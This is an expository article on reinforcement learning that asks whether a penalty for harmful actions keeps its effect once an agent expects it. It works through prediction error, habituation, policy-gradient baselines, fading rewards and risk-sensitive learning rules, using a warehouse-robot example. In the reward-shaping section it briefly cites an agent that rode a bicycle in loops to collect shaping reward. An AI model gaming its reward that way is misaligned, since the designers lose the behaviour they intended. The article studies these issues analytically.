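# Should Penalties for Harmful Actions Stop Registering Once the Agent Expects Them?

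## What it means for a penalty to stop registering

In reinforcement learning, an agent, which may be an animal, a person or a computer program, tries actions, receives rewards and penalties, and comes to favour the actions that bring better results. A penalty is a negative signal that the agent receives because of something it did. In many models, the agent learns only from the difference between what it received and what it expected. A penalty that surprises the agent the first time therefore drives almost no learning the fiftieth time, when the agent expects it.

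Suppose a warehouse robot loses points whenever it knocks into a worker, and after enough collisions it expects the loss. Whether its designers should keep the penalty from fading, so that the fiftieth collision registers as strongly as the first, depends on what "registers" means. It can mean how much the robot learns from the penalty, how strongly it reacts, or how much the penalty takes off the total that the robot tries to maximise. One of these can disappear while the others remain.

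### Value and prediction error

Suppose an agent chooses again and again between two actions. The safe action pays 1. The harmful action pays 3 and draws a penalty of 5, so it nets −2. The agent does not know these numbers. It keeps a value for each action, meaning a stored estimate of how good or bad the action will turn out to be, and both values start at 0. After every outcome it works out the prediction error, which is the outcome received minus the outcome expected, and moves the value part of the way towards what happened:

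new value = old value + learning rate × prediction error

The learning rate is a number between 0 and 1. At a rate of 0.5 the agent corrects half of each error, and its first four tries of the harmful action go like this:

| Try | Expected | Received | Prediction error | New value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −2 | −2 | −1 |
| 2 | −1 | −2 | −1 | −1.5 |
| 3 | −1.5 | −2 | −0.5 | −1.75 |
| 4 | −1.75 | −2 | −0.25 | −1.875 |

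Each error is half the one before. After n tries the harmful action's value is −2 × (1 − 0.5ⁿ), which approaches −2, and by the tenth try the error is only about −0.004. The safe action's value approaches 1 by the same rule. An agent that picks the action with the higher value therefore comes to prefer the safe one by a margin of about 3. It keeps avoiding the harmful action even when the penalty produces almost no error, because its choice depends on the stored values. Similarly, a driver who expects a £50 fine for parking on a certain corner isn't surprised by the ticket but still has to pay it.

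Few learners would work through the table in order. After one penalty, the harmful action has an estimated value of −1 and the untried safe action has a value of 0, so an agent that always takes the higher-valued action switches at once and never goes back. Its behaviour is then right, although its estimate is still off by half. It has to explore to reach the later rows. *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (Jensen, 2023) describes a common method called the ε-greedy rule, in which the agent usually takes the action with the highest estimated value but takes a random one with a small probability ε.

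The psychologists Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner proposed an update rule of this form in 1972 to explain classical conditioning, in which an animal learns that one event signals another. They added the step of calculating the error from the combined prediction of every signal present, which explains an effect called blocking. Experimenters first play a tone before a puff of air to a rabbit's eye, repeating this until the rabbit closes its inner eyelid at the tone. They then present the tone and a light together, followed by the same puff. When they later present the light alone, the rabbit hardly responds. The tone already fully predicted the puff, so there was no error from which the rabbit could learn about the light.

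Rescorla and Wagner's model treats a whole trial as one step. Temporal-difference learning applies the same idea from moment to moment, with the error defined as

prediction error = reward now + γ × value of the next situation − value of the present situation

where γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much the future weighs. Say the harmful action leads through a corridor, where nothing happens, into a room where the agent collects its net −2. Keep the learning rate at 0.5 and set γ to 1. On the first visit the only error is the −2 in the room, which brings the room's value to −1. On the second visit the agent meets an error of −1 while still in the corridor, before anything bad has happened, because the next situation now has a negative value. Bad news travels backwards to the earliest reliable warning. Neuroscientists have reported a similar backward shift, for rewards,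 in the activity of dopamine-producing brain cells.

Values also depend on how the agent behaves. Jensen demonstrates this with a small grid that has a cliff along one edge. The agent gets −100 for stepping off, +50 for reaching the goal, and −1 for every other step. The squares beside the cliff have low values if the agent moves at random, since it often falls, but high values if it follows the best route. The penalty for falling is 100 in both cases. It no longer lowers the values of those squares in the second case because the agent no longer falls, but an observer could easily mistake this for the penalty having lost its effect.

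### When a vanished error matters

In the simple version of the example, nothing is lost when the error goes to zero. Problems arise when the value is incomplete or something later disturbs it.

Blocking is one such case. Suppose the harmful action has always involved containers with a red label, and the red label has the full value of −2. Someone then adds a yellow label to the same containers. The penalties continue, but the agent already expects them, so the yellow label gets a value of 0. If the containers later have only the yellow label, the agent won't predict harm, even though it was penalized many times when that label was present.

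Chance is another. If only half of the harmful acts draw the penalty, the outcomes are 3 and −2 in a random order. Their average of 0.5 is still worse than the safe action's 1, but the errors now only average to zero instead of disappearing. An agent that holds the correct value of 0.5 moves to 1.75 after one harmful act goes unpenalized, which makes the harmful action look better than the safe one. At a learning rate of 0.1, this would take three unpenalized acts in a row. Learning from an unreliable penalty therefore takes much longer to finish than the table suggests.

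If a reset makes the agent forget, returning both values to 0, the next penalty again produces the full error of −2. The rule needs no special provision to relearn what was lost, but the agent must commit another harmful act first. If the penalty stops altogether, the same rule raises the value. An agent that expects −2 and receives 3 registers an error of +5, and its value rises to 0.5. A second unpenalised act takes it to 1.75. Two such acts are enough to undo long training because that training never brought the value below −2.

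### Habituation and sensitisation

A person who moves next to a railway line wakes at every night train for a week or two and then sleeps through them. This is habituation, a declining response to a repeated stimulus, whether or not anything predicted the stimulus. The current definition, which the review *Habituation to pain* takes from Rankin and colleagues (2009), excludes declines caused by tired senses or muscles.

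*Habituation as optimal filtering* (Gershman, 2024) lists the ten characteristics researchers use to identify habituation. The response to a stimulus falls with repetition until it levels off. It recovers at least partly after a rest, and falls faster or further in later rounds. The response also falls faster when the stimulus is more frequent or weaker, and a very intense stimulus may produce no decline. The decline is partly specific to the stimulus. A different, usually strong, stimulus can restore the response, but this effect also weakens if that second stimulus is repeated. Repetition after the response has levelled off can delay recovery, and some of the changes last for days or weeks.

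Smart, Shvartsman and Mönnigmann (2026), in *Dynamical principles of habituation across substrates and scales*, say that only the decline and the recovery are essential to habituation. Both occur in *Stentor*, a single-celled pond organism that contracts when jolted, and in a simple electronic circuit with a capacitor and diodes. Smart and colleagues also distinguish habituation from adaptation, in which a system's output settles to a set level while the input stays on.

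The recovery requirement distinguishes habituation from a vanishing prediction error, because a habituated response grows back after a rest. If the agent in the example rests for a month after its fourth penalty, its value under the plain update rule is still −1.875, so the fifth penalty produces an error of −0.125, the same as without the rest.

In animals, habituation is harder to separate from expectation, and some theorists have held that they are the same thing. Gershman credits Evgeny Sokolov with the early suggestion that an animal compares each stimulus with an internal expectation and responds in proportion to the mismatch. According to *Environmental Context Modulates Habituation of Visually Evoked Defensive Behavior*, Wagner later proposed that the surroundings come to predict the repeated stimulus and so weaken the response to it. If he was right, habituation should depend on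 where the animal is. *Context-Specific Habituation* (Dissegna, Turatto and Chiandetti, 2021) reviews evidence that habituation can be specific to the setting in which it developed. But *Habituation mechanisms and their impact on cognitive function* (Schmid, Wilson and Rankin, 2015) reports an experiment on mice in which lasting habituation of the startle response carried over to a new setting. Expectation therefore seems to be one of several ways habituation can arise.

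Repetition can also strengthen a response, which is called sensitisation. In the older "dual-process" theory, which Schmid and colleagues trace to Groves and Thompson (1970), habituation and sensitisation are independent processes with opposite effects, and the observed behaviour is the net result. Sensitisation is most likely when the stimulus is annoying or aversive.

Gershman derives both effects from a single calculation. In his model, the organism estimates the stimulus's intensity with some uncertainty, and the strength of its response equals the probability that the true intensity is above a danger threshold. If the estimate is one unit below the threshold and the uncertainty (a standard deviation) is 2, that probability is 31%. Repetition reduces the uncertainty. When it has fallen to 0.5, the probability is 2%, and the response to this weak stimulus has habituated. If the estimate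 is instead one unit above the threshold, the same reduction in uncertainty raises the probability from 69% to 98%, so the response to a strong stimulus grows with repetition.

Penalties are meant to be unpleasant, so experiments on repeated pain are relevant to whether they stop registering. *Stable individual differences in habituation and sensitization to prolonged painful stimulation* cites samples in which most people habituated to repeated pain, one in which most became more sensitive, and several that split nearly evenly. Both responses are plausibly useful, since becoming more sensitive protects against an injury that may be getting worse, and habituating saves effort on pain that is unavoidable and harmless. We therefore can't assume that a penalty will produce a weaker reaction just because it is repeated.

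An animal could stop flinching at a shock and still refuse to press the lever that delivers it, so a weaker reaction does not mean weaker avoidance either. It would be more worrying if repetition made a consequence less effective at changing behaviour. Lloyd, Medina and colleagues (2014), in *Habituation of reinforcer effectiveness*, argue that this happens to rewards. Animals that worked to switch on a light worked less and less within a session, and they worked less when the rate of reward was higher, the reverse of the usual finding with food. Since animals do not consume light, satiation cannot explain the drop. Lloyd and colleagues place stimuli on a continuum from mere sensory events to food, water and pain, and expect the biologically important ones to lose their effectiveness much more slowly. Their evidence on this point comes from rewards, so where they place pain is a hypothesis.

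### Fading penalties

An agent chooses actions based on its values, which it learns from whatever it counts as reward. A fading penalty is one that the agent counts as smaller as it comes to expect it. This reduction happens in the number the agent learns from, before any learning takes place.

Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan (2022), in *The pursuit of happiness*, built agents with a reward of roughly this kind in order to study why people get used to good fortune. They distinguish the objective reward, which the task pays out, from the subjective reward, which the agent uses for learning. Their subjective reward is a weighted sum of three terms. One is the objective reward r, another compares r with a fixed level of aspiration, and the remaining one is

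r − Q(s, a)

where Q(s, a) is the value that the agent already assigns to taking action a in situation s. As Dubey and colleagues note, this is close to the ordinary prediction error. The difference lies in where the agent uses it. In the standard rule the subtraction produces a correction to the value and has no further role. In theirs the result goes back in as reward, and the agent subtracts its expectation again when it calculates the error.

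Their term subtracts the entire expected value, gains and penalties alike. Letting the penalty fade shrinks only the 5 and leaves the harmful action's gain of 3 intact. Whether behaviour changes depends on exactly what the agent subtracts. Suppose the counted penalty halves with each collision, from 5 to 2.5 to 1.25, although the third collision injures the worker as badly as the first. The harmful action then nets −2, 0.5 and 1.75, and the last of these exceeds the safe action's 1. Once the counted penalty falls below 2, an agent that learns accurately from its own reward will learn to prefer the harmful action.

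A fading penalty therefore threatens safety directly, while a vanishing error or a habituated reaction does so only if it leaves a gap in what the agent has learned or causes the agent to count harm less.

### What a persistent penalty would be

A persistent penalty is designed so that its effect does not shrink when the agent comes to expect it. It would take a different form for each quantity that can fade.

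For reward, persistence means that the agent counts the full penalty of 5 every time. A standard learner already does this unless the designer adds a rule that discounts the penalty. Its reward for the harmful action is −2 on both the first try and the thousandth.

If "registering" refers to the agent's reaction, a penalty keeps registering when the reaction it triggers, such as a startle, a pause or a retreat, is as strong after many repetitions as it was at the start. This would not by itself change any stored value. An agent could stop after every collision for as long as it operates and still assign collisions the same value as an agent that keeps moving.

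A persistent prediction error would be stranger, because the agent would keep correcting its estimate after the estimate was accurate. If the error stayed at −2 after every harmful act, then at a learning rate of 0.5 the value would fall by 1 each time, from 0 to −1, −2, −3 and so on without limit. After ten acts it would be −10, even though each outcome had been −2.

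## When subtracting the expected penalty changes behaviour

Subtracting an expected penalty is harmless on average if the agent subtracts the same amount from every available action. If it subtracts more from the harmful action than from the others, it can end up preferring harm. The difference is easiest to see in policy-gradient agents, which keep a probability for each action (together, these form the agent's policy) and adjust the probabilities directly after each outcome instead of comparing stored values. Most of these agents subtract a baseline from each reward, usually an estimate of how well they do on average in that situation. The remainder, called the advantage, makes an action more likely if it is positive and less likely if it is negative.

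### The same baseline for every action

Let π(a|s) be the probability of action a in situation s, r(a) the reward for that action, and b(s) the baseline. The average update is

Σ π(a|s) × (r(a) − b(s)) × ∇ log π(a|s)

where the sum runs over the actions, and ∇ log π(a|s) is the direction in which the agent would have to change its settings to make a more likely. Thomas and Brunskill (2017), in *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation and Action-Dependent Baselines*, give a short proof that the baseline contributes nothing to this average:

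Σ π(a|s) × b(s) × ∇ log π(a|s) = b(s) × Σ ∇π(a|s) = b(s) × ∇1 = 0

Because b(s) is the same for every action, it can move outside the sum. Since π × ∇ log π equals ∇π, the remaining sum is the gradient of the total probability. That total is always 1, so its gradient is zero.

In the running example, the harmful action gives a net reward of −2 and the safe action gives a reward of 1. Suppose the agent takes the harmful action with probability 1/(1 + e^−θ), where θ is a single number that learning adjusts. It currently takes each action half the time. The table gives the change in θ after each action, before the agent multiplies it by the learning rate.

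| Baseline | Change after harmful action | Change after safe action | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | −0.5 | −0.75 |
| −0.5 (the average outcome) | −0.75 | −0.75 | −0.75 |
| −2 (the harmful outcome) | 0 | −1.5 | −0.75 |
| −3 (worse than either outcome) | +0.5 | −2 | −0.75 |

With a baseline of −2, the agent fully expects the penalty and learns nothing from a harmful act. It still learns to avoid harm at the same average rate, because the safe action's reward is now 3 above the baseline.

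A baseline of −3 is riskier. The agent expects −3 and gets −2, so each harmful act makes the next one more likely. Safe acts more than offset this as long as the agent keeps trying them, but an early run of harmful acts could make safe acts very rare. *Beyond variance reduction* (Chung, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) demonstrated this with a baseline of −1 and two actions that gave rewards of 1 and 0. The experiment used natural policy gradient, a variant that takes larger steps after unlikely actions. Depending on the step size, 5, 14 or 22 out of 100 runs settled on the worse action. The paper also proved that with any fixed baseline below 0, the agent has some chance of choosing the worse action forever. Any baseline between the two rewards removes that chance.

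*The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (Mei et al., 2023) studies a baseline that always equals the agent's current average outcome. With this baseline and a suitable step size, natural policy gradient reaches the best policy with probability 1, because the baseline keeps the best action's probability from falling to zero. An accurate expectation of the penalty therefore helps the agent stop doing harm, while an exaggerated one can make the harm permanent.

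In practice, subtracting the expected penalty can change behaviour when an agent nearly always takes the harmful action. If it always does, its average outcome is −2, so its advantage is zero every time and nothing pushes it away from the harmful action until it tries something else. An agent that takes the harmful action 99% of the time is almost as stuck. Its baseline is −1.97, so a harmful act has an advantage of −0.03 and a safe one has an advantage of 2.97. About 99% of the average push towards safety comes from the one try in a hundred that is safe. *What Broke & Why* (2026) uses the term "advantage collapse" for the same problem in language models, which occurs when every answer in a group gets the same score.

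Removing the baseline wouldn't change the behaviour of an agent that does harm every time, because the size of each change to θ after a harmful act is also proportional to the probability of the safe action, which is zero. The agent lacks experience of the safe action. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, similarly notes that agents that learn values cannot estimate the value of actions they never try.

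### An expectation specific to the harmful action

The proof fails if the baseline depends on the action. As Thomas and Brunskill point out, b(s, a) can't move outside the sum over actions, so its contribution need not be zero. Suppose the agent takes each action half the time and subtracts the expected penalty of −5 from the harmful action only. The harmful action then counts as 3 and the safe one as 1, so θ changes by +0.5 on average. The agent learns to take the harmful action more often, even though it receives every penalty in full and predicts each one correctly.

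The ordinary value rule also subtracts an expectation specific to the action, but it avoids this problem because it adds the resulting error to the same stored value that it subtracted. The expectation therefore stays in the total that the agent uses to choose. In Thomas and Brunskill's similar remedy for policy gradients, the learner estimates what remains after subtracting the action-specific baseline, then adds the baseline back before updating the policy.

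Engineers can get this wrong without noticing. *The Mirage of Action-Dependent Baselines in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) examined the code behind published methods that used action-specific baselines and found that subtle implementation decisions had biased the updates. The bias happened to improve performance on those tasks, but nobody was testing whether it weakened a penalty.

A fading penalty makes the same subtraction in the reward itself. If the penalty fades by a fraction h, the harmful action is worth

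3 − 5 × (1 − h)

This is −2 when h is 0 and 3 when the penalty has faded completely. It equals the safe action's 1 at h = 0.6, and above that, an agent that learns its own rewards perfectly will choose harm. In general, if the harmful action gains g, the penalty is c and the safe action pays s, the threshold is

h = 1 − (g − s)/c

A larger penalty can fade by a greater percentage before the harmful action becomes the better choice. A penalty of 20, for example, could fade by up to 90%. However, if the harmful action earns more reward than the safe one before penalties, no finite penalty will deter it after fading completely. If the counted penalty halves with every harmful act, as in the earlier example, doubling the initial penalty from 5 to 10 delays the switch to harm by only one act.

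Research on reward shaping, the practice of adding extra rewards to speed up learning, has studied which changes to a reward are safe. Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020), in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, describe an agent that was learning to ride a bicycle towards a goal and instead rode in a loop, collecting the extra reward again and again. They also cite a 1999 result by Andrew Ng and colleagues. An added reward leaves the best policy unchanged if it has the form

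γ × Φ(next situation) − Φ(present situation)

where Φ assigns a number to each situation. Over a whole run, these terms cancel except at the two ends. A discount on the penalty for one particular action does not have this form.

Behboudian and colleagues use fading to erase a signal on purpose. In their method, an adviser's rewards bias the agent's choices early in training, and the weight on this bias then falls steadily to zero. They tested it with an adviser who rewarded moves away from the goal, and the agent still learned the shortest route. Fading is useful there because the advice might be bad. But a designer who penalises an agent for injuring people would not want a method that guarantees the penalty will have no effect on the final policy.

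### Penalties that accumulate

A designer might respond by subtracting nothing at all, so that each penalty goes straight into the stored value:

new value = old value − learning rate × penalty

If we ignore the gain of 3 and count only the penalty of 5, with a learning rate of 0.1, each harmful act lowers the value by 0.5. The value reaches −5 after 10 acts and −50 after 100. Under the ordinary rule, it would be about −3.3 after 10 acts and would never go below −5.

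An agent that can avoid the action will usually do so long before the action's value reaches −50. But it may still collect penalties when it explores, when it makes mistakes, or when every available route carries some risk. The value then depends on how often the agent was penalised as well as how large each penalty was. Suppose the warehouse robot loses 0.5 for scuffing a shelf, which it has done 100 times, and 5 for hitting a worker, which it has done once. Scuffing has a value of −5 and hitting a worker has a value of −0.5, so if the robot has to choose between them, it hits the worker.

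An agent using the accumulating rule also can't unlearn a penalty. If the designer abolishes the penalty, the accumulating rule adds zero on each try and the stored value stays at −50, whereas the ordinary rule roughly halves the stored value within seven tries.

A leak fixes the runaway. Before adding each penalty, the agent shrinks the stored value by a fraction φ:

new value = (1 − φ) × old value − 0.5

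The value stops falling when the leak removes exactly as much as the penalty adds, at −0.5/φ. A leak of 0.01 puts the floor at −50, one of 0.05 puts it at −10, and one of 0.1 puts it at −5. With a leak of 0.1, equal to the learning rate, the rule becomes

new value = old value + 0.1 × (−5 − old value)

which is the ordinary prediction-error rule. So subtracting the expectation can be understood as a leak of exactly the right size to make the value settle at the true penalty. A smaller leak exaggerates the penalty by a fixed factor, which might be acceptable to a designer who wants extra caution.

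A leak that acts all the time has different effects from one that acts only when a penalty arrives. Kato and Morita (2016), in *Forgetting in Reinforcement Learning Links Sustained Dopamine Signals to Motivation*, modelled an ordinary prediction-error learner whose values decay at every time step, including the values of actions it isn't taking. The agent moved through seven states towards a reward, choosing at each step whether to go or stay. Without decay, the values of going and staying both rose to nearly the full reward, and the agent slowed down. With a decay of 1% or 2% per step, it kept moving quickly. Its prediction errors persisted because it had to keep relearning the values that decayed.

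Their task had no penalties, but the same arithmetic applies to them. With a learning rate of 0.1, a decay of 0.01 and a penalty of 5 at every step, the value settles near −4.55 and the error stays near −0.45. Forgetting thus keeps an error in place without the runaway, but the learned value slightly underestimates the penalty.

The drawback is that once the agent starts avoiding the harmful action, that action's value drifts towards zero because no new penalties lower it again. This causes no problem in the running example because the safe action's value stays above zero. But suppose the safe action is a slow detour that gives a reward of −1. Its value settles at about −0.91, while the harmful action's value rises from −2 and passes it after about 80 steps. The agent then tries the harmful action again.

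### Fading everything at once

The best case for letting expectation reduce reward comes from the simulations by Dubey and colleagues. With a weight on each of its three terms, and ρ for the aspiration level, their agents' subjective reward is

w₁ × r + w₂ × (r − Q) + w₃ × (r − ρ)

The agents moved around a small grid with walls and collected 1 point for every step at a food location. Some squares held poison, which took away a point, and others were sinkholes that were hard to leave. Dubey and colleagues tried 1,330 combinations of weights and judged each agent only by the points it collected from the task. The table shows the average score of the best agent of each type.

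| Environment | Task reward only | Expectation only | Comparison only | Expectation and comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food stays put, agent may stay there | 1,322 | 1,447 | 2,097 | 2,067 |
| Food stays put, agent moved away on arrival | 383 | 385 | 772 | 757 |
| Food moves every 1,250 steps | 840 | 1,483 | 2,669 | 2,846 |
| Larger grid, agent moved away on arrival | low | low | 103 | 130 |

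Most of the gain came from comparison. An agent with an aspiration level counts every square without food as a small loss, so it avoids squares it has already visited and finds the food sooner. Expectation alone made little difference when the food stayed in place, since the gap between 1,322 and 1,447 is small relative to the standard deviations of around 600. But expectation helped a lot when the food moved. In a simpler version with four squares, an agent that learned from task reward alone valued the food square at 100 and kept returning long after the food had gone. With expectation and comparison, the square's value settled at 1.04 and the agent soon stopped returning to it.

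The advantage therefore came mostly from giving up on rewards that had disappeared. We can learn little about harmful temptations from the poison squares, because they offered no gain in exchange for the lost point. Dubey and colleagues also got the same qualitative results without poison or sinkholes.

For a choice with immediate consequences, a little algebra shows what the expectation term does. Leave out comparison by setting w₃ to 0. Learning stops when the value equals the reward that the agent counts:

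Q = w₁r + w₂(r − Q)

Moving the Q terms to one side gives

Q = (w₁ + w₂)r / (1 + w₂)

If w₁ is less than 1, every value shrinks by the same factor, so the order of the actions stays the same. (If w₁ is 1, the values don't shrink.) With w₁ = 0 and w₂ = 0.5, the factor is one third. The harmful action's −2 becomes −0.67, the safe action's 1 becomes 0.33, and the agent still chooses the safe action. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) states the general principle that multiplying all rewards by the same positive number never changes which policies are best. Consistent with this, the expectation term made almost no difference when Dubey and colleagues simulated agents making a simple choice among ten options with immediate payoffs.

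If only the penalty fades, with the same weights, the counted penalty settles at a third of 5, or 1.67, while the gain of 3 and the safe action's 1 keep their full size. The harmful action is then worth 1.33, so the agent prefers it. Fading only the penalty shrinks it relative to the gains, whereas fading everything equally would keep their proportions the same.

Even equal fading becomes dangerous when the penalty comes later than the gain. Over several steps, the fixed point is

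Q = ((w₁ + w₂)r + γ × value of the next situation) / (1 + w₂)

so the agent discounts the future by γ/(1 + w₂) per step instead of γ. Dubey and colleagues used γ = 0.99, and their best expectation-only agent for the moving food had w₂ = 0.9, which gives a discount of about 0.52 per step. Suppose the gain of 3 comes at once and the penalty of 5 comes two steps later. An ordinary agent with γ = 0.99 values the harmful action at about −1.9. For the habituating agent it is about 1.64 against 1 for the safe action, before both shrink by the same factor, so that agent chooses harm. *Preference Distillation via Value based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves a related result: adding a multiple of an action's value to its reward can change which policy is best.

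Agents with these reward functions scored lower in the simulations when w₂ or the aspiration level was too high. In the larger grid, the comparison-only agent developed an aversion to food. Each time it reached the food, it was moved back to squares that it counted as losses, and their values sank with every visit. It eventually took three steps to reach food that was one step away. Adding the expectation term fixed this, because an agent that expects a bad outcome and receives zero counts the difference as a gain, which stops the value from sinking further. In this case, habituation keeps penalties from accumulating into excessive pessimism.

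### Whether a penalty that never fades makes an agent unhappy

The choice between a persistent reward and a persistent error could also matter for the agent's welfare, if it has any. Daswani and Leike (2015), in *A Definition of Happiness for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, define an agent's happiness at each moment as its temporal-difference error, which is positive when things go better than the agent expected. They distinguish this from reward, which they identify with pleasure. One of their reasons is that adding 10 to every reward would leave the agent's task and its best actions unchanged, so it shouldn't make the agent happier.

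They prove that expected happiness is zero for an agent that knows its world. If the agent always takes the harmful action and correctly expects −2, receiving it leaves the agent neither happy nor unhappy. An agent that has learned the value of the best policy but doesn't follow it can never be happy on average. Suppose an agent knows it could get 1, but random exploration makes it take the harmful action one time in ten. Its happiness is −3 on those occasions and zero otherwise, for an average of −0.3. On this definition, counting the full penalty every time does not by itself make a well-informed agent unhappy, but forcing it to keep making mistakes does.

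A designer could keep the error from shrinking by holding the agent's estimate at zero, so that it never comes to expect the penalty. Every harmful act would then bring a happiness of −2, but the agent would never learn from its stored values to avoid such acts. Under the accumulating rule, if an agent's estimate has sunk to −50 and it then receives a penalty of 5, its happiness is +45, because things went much better than it expected. Daswani and Leike note that a pessimistic agent whose estimates always stayed low enough would be happy at every step but wouldn't act sensibly.

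It is unclear whether the definition captures happiness even in people. Daswani and Leike tested it on data from a smartphone game in which thousands of players chose between sure rewards and gambles and rated their happiness as they played. The definition's predictions had an average correlation of 0.56 with the ratings, compared with 0.59 for a model based on reward alone. Daswani and Leike call the result inconclusive because the expected reward in the game was close to zero, so the two models made similar predictions.

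They also leave open whether any artificial agent consciously experiences happiness, but they cite Brian Tomasik's argument that even current reinforcement-learning agents might matter morally. If he is right and their definition of happiness is roughly correct, a designer has a moral reason to make the penalty persist in the reward and let the prediction error fade.

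## Learning rules that give losses extra weight

A designer who wants penalties to keep affecting an agent that expects them could leave the reward as it is and make the agent learn more from bad surprises than from good ones. These rules belong to risk-sensitive reinforcement learning, which studies agents that take into account the uncertainty of their outcomes as well as the average. The rules make an agent more cautious while it can't tell whether a penalty will come, but most of them have no extra effect once it can.

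### More weight on bad surprises

Oliver Mihatsch and Ralph Neuneier proposed a simple rule of this kind in 2002. Delétang, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2021), in *Model-Free Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, write it as the ordinary update with one extra factor:

new value = old value + learning rate × weight × prediction error

The weight is 1 − κ if the error is positive and 1 + κ if it is negative, where κ is a number between −1 and 1 that the designer chooses. At κ = 0 this is the ordinary rule, and a positive κ makes the agent cautious.

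Suppose an action costs the agent 10 one time in ten and nothing otherwise. The average outcome is −1, and the ordinary rule settles there. With κ = 0.5, good surprises get half their usual weight and bad ones get one and a half times theirs. The value V settles where the average upward push equals the average downward push:

0.9 × 0.5 × (0 − V) + 0.1 × 1.5 × (−10 − V) = 0

The solution is V = −2.5. At a learning rate of 0.1, a harmless outcome then raises the value by 0.125 and a loss lowers it by 1.125, so it takes nine harmless outcomes to make up for one loss. The agent always receives either 0 or −10, so every outcome is still a surprise, and the bad surprises keep their extra weight.

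Giving losses extra weight is equivalent to exaggerating the chance of a loss. *Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Shen, Tobia and colleagues, 2013) calls the exaggerated chance a subjective probability. Mihatsch and Neuneier's rule in effect multiplies the odds of the loss by (1 + κ)/(1 − κ), which is 3 when κ = 0.5. The true odds of 1 to 9 become 3 to 9, so the agent values the action as if the loss came 25% of the time rather than 10%.

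The exaggeration is useful when an agent often escapes its penalty. In the running example (a gain of 3 and a penalty of 5, against a safe 1), an ordinary agent learns to prefer the safe action only if more than 40% of harmful acts are penalized. For a cautious agent with κ = 0.5, the threshold is about 18%. If inspectors catch a quarter of harmful acts, the ordinary agent values the harmful action at 1.75 and chooses it, while the cautious agent values it at 0.5 and chooses the safe action.

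### When the penalty is certain

If every harmful act is penalized, the harmful action nets −2 each time. With κ = 0.5 and a learning rate of 0.5, its value goes from 0 to −1.5, then −1.875, then about −1.97. It approaches −2 faster than under the ordinary rule but doesn't go beyond it, because the extra weight multiplies an error that shrinks to zero. No choice of κ changes where the value settles. Shen and colleagues build the same property into their more general framework, reasoning that there is no risk without uncertainty.

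The cautious rule slows forgetting. If the penalty is abolished, it takes four unpenalised acts instead of two before the harmful action looks better than the safe one, because good surprises count half as much.

Delétang and colleagues developed a smoother version, in which the weight changes gradually with the size of the error. They prove that if the outcomes follow a normal distribution, the value settles at

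mean + (β/2) × variance

where a negative β makes the agent cautious. With a mean of −1, a variance of 4 and β = −0.5, the value is −2. If the penalty is certain, the variance is zero and only the mean remains.

Under this formula, the agent values an action less when its reward is uncertain, even if the uncertainty has nothing to do with harm. Extra weight on bad surprises can therefore push an agent towards a harmful action if its outcome is more predictable than the safe one's. Suppose the safe action gives a reward of 0 or 2 with equal probability, for an average of 1. Under Mihatsch and Neuneier's rule with κ = 0.5, its value is only 0.5. The agent would then prefer a harmful action that reliably yields 0.8 after its penalty, while an ordinary agent would still choose the safe action.

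A strongly cautious agent may also fail to correct an estimate that starts far too low. Nearly every outcome is then better than expected, and the smooth rule gives such outcomes very little weight. With β = −4, an outcome 5 above the estimate gets about four billionths of its ordinary weight. Delétang and colleagues suggest setting a minimum weight, especially during the first few updates.

### Averaging the worst cases

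Another approach judges each action by its conditional value at risk, or CVaR, which is the average outcome in the worst part of the distribution. For the action that loses 10 one time in ten, the worst 10% of cases are all losses, so their average is −10. Half of the worst 20% are losses, so the average is −5. The worst 40% average −2.5, which happens to match the value from Mihatsch and Neuneier's rule with κ = 0.5. Averaging all cases gives the ordinary average of −1.

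Mahajan and Seymour (2026), in *Natural and engineered safe reinforcement learning*, point out that subtracting the variance treats good luck as a risk, a defect that CVaR avoids. Suppose an action that always paid 1 now pays 10 one time in ten and 1 otherwise. Its average rises to 1.9, but its variance rises from 0 to 7.29, so an agent that subtracts half the variance would value it at about −1.7, even though the action has only improved. Its CVaR, here the average of the worst 10% of outcomes, is still 1.

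CVaR also gives no extra weight to a penalty that is certain. If the harmful action always nets −2, the average of its worst 10% of outcomes is also −2.

Judging actions by their worst outcomes also slows learning, since an agent that looks only at the worst 1% gets about one relevant outcome in every hundred tries. Mahajan and Seymour cite a proof that agents face a general trade-off between sensitivity to risk and the amount of experience they need.

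When the agent makes several choices in a row, the designer must decide whether to apply CVaR once to the total or again at every step. Suppose the agent takes the risky action twice. It loses 20 in 1% of cases and 10 in another 18%, so applying CVaR once gives −11, the average of the worst tenth of the totals. Applying CVaR at each step counts −10 both times and gives −20, as though the agent were sure to be unlucky twice. In practice, the step-by-step version isn't always more cautious. Mahajan and Seymour mention early results in which applying CVaR once produced more caution within a single trial of a game where players inflate a balloon that may burst.

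### Keeping the whole spread of outcomes

An agent has to know more than an average to work out its worst cases. In distributional learning, it learns how likely each possible outcome is. One way to do this is to keep many estimates for the same action, each with a different κ. The table compares two actions that both lose 1 on average.

| κ | Certain loss of 1 | One chance in ten of losing 10 |
|---|---|---|
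| −0.5 | −1 | −0.36 |
| 0 | −1 | −1 |
| 0.5 | −1 | −2.5 |
| 0.8 | −1 | −5 |
| 0.9 | −1 | −6.79 |

An ordinary agent has only the row for κ = 0, so it can't tell the two actions apart. A distributional agent can, because its estimates differ from one another only for the uncertain loss. It could also become more cautious later by relying on the lower rows, without first receiving more penalties. The average prediction error may have fallen to zero by then, but the agent's estimates still reflect how large the occasional loss is.

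### Never revising an estimate upwards

As κ approaches 1, good surprises count for less, and the value of the risky action in the table approaches its worst outcome of −10. Matthias Heger's worst-case learning, published in 1994, counts only the worst outcome. *On Avoidance Learning with Partial Observability* (Ameloot, 2016) describes an agent that remembers the largest loss it has ever received for each action in each situation and chooses the action whose largest loss is smallest. After a single loss of 10, this agent values the risky action at −10 forever.

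Unlike the other rules, this one preserves learned caution even if the penalty stops. It still doesn't exaggerate a penalty that is certain, but the agent will never revise its estimate, however many acts go unpenalised.

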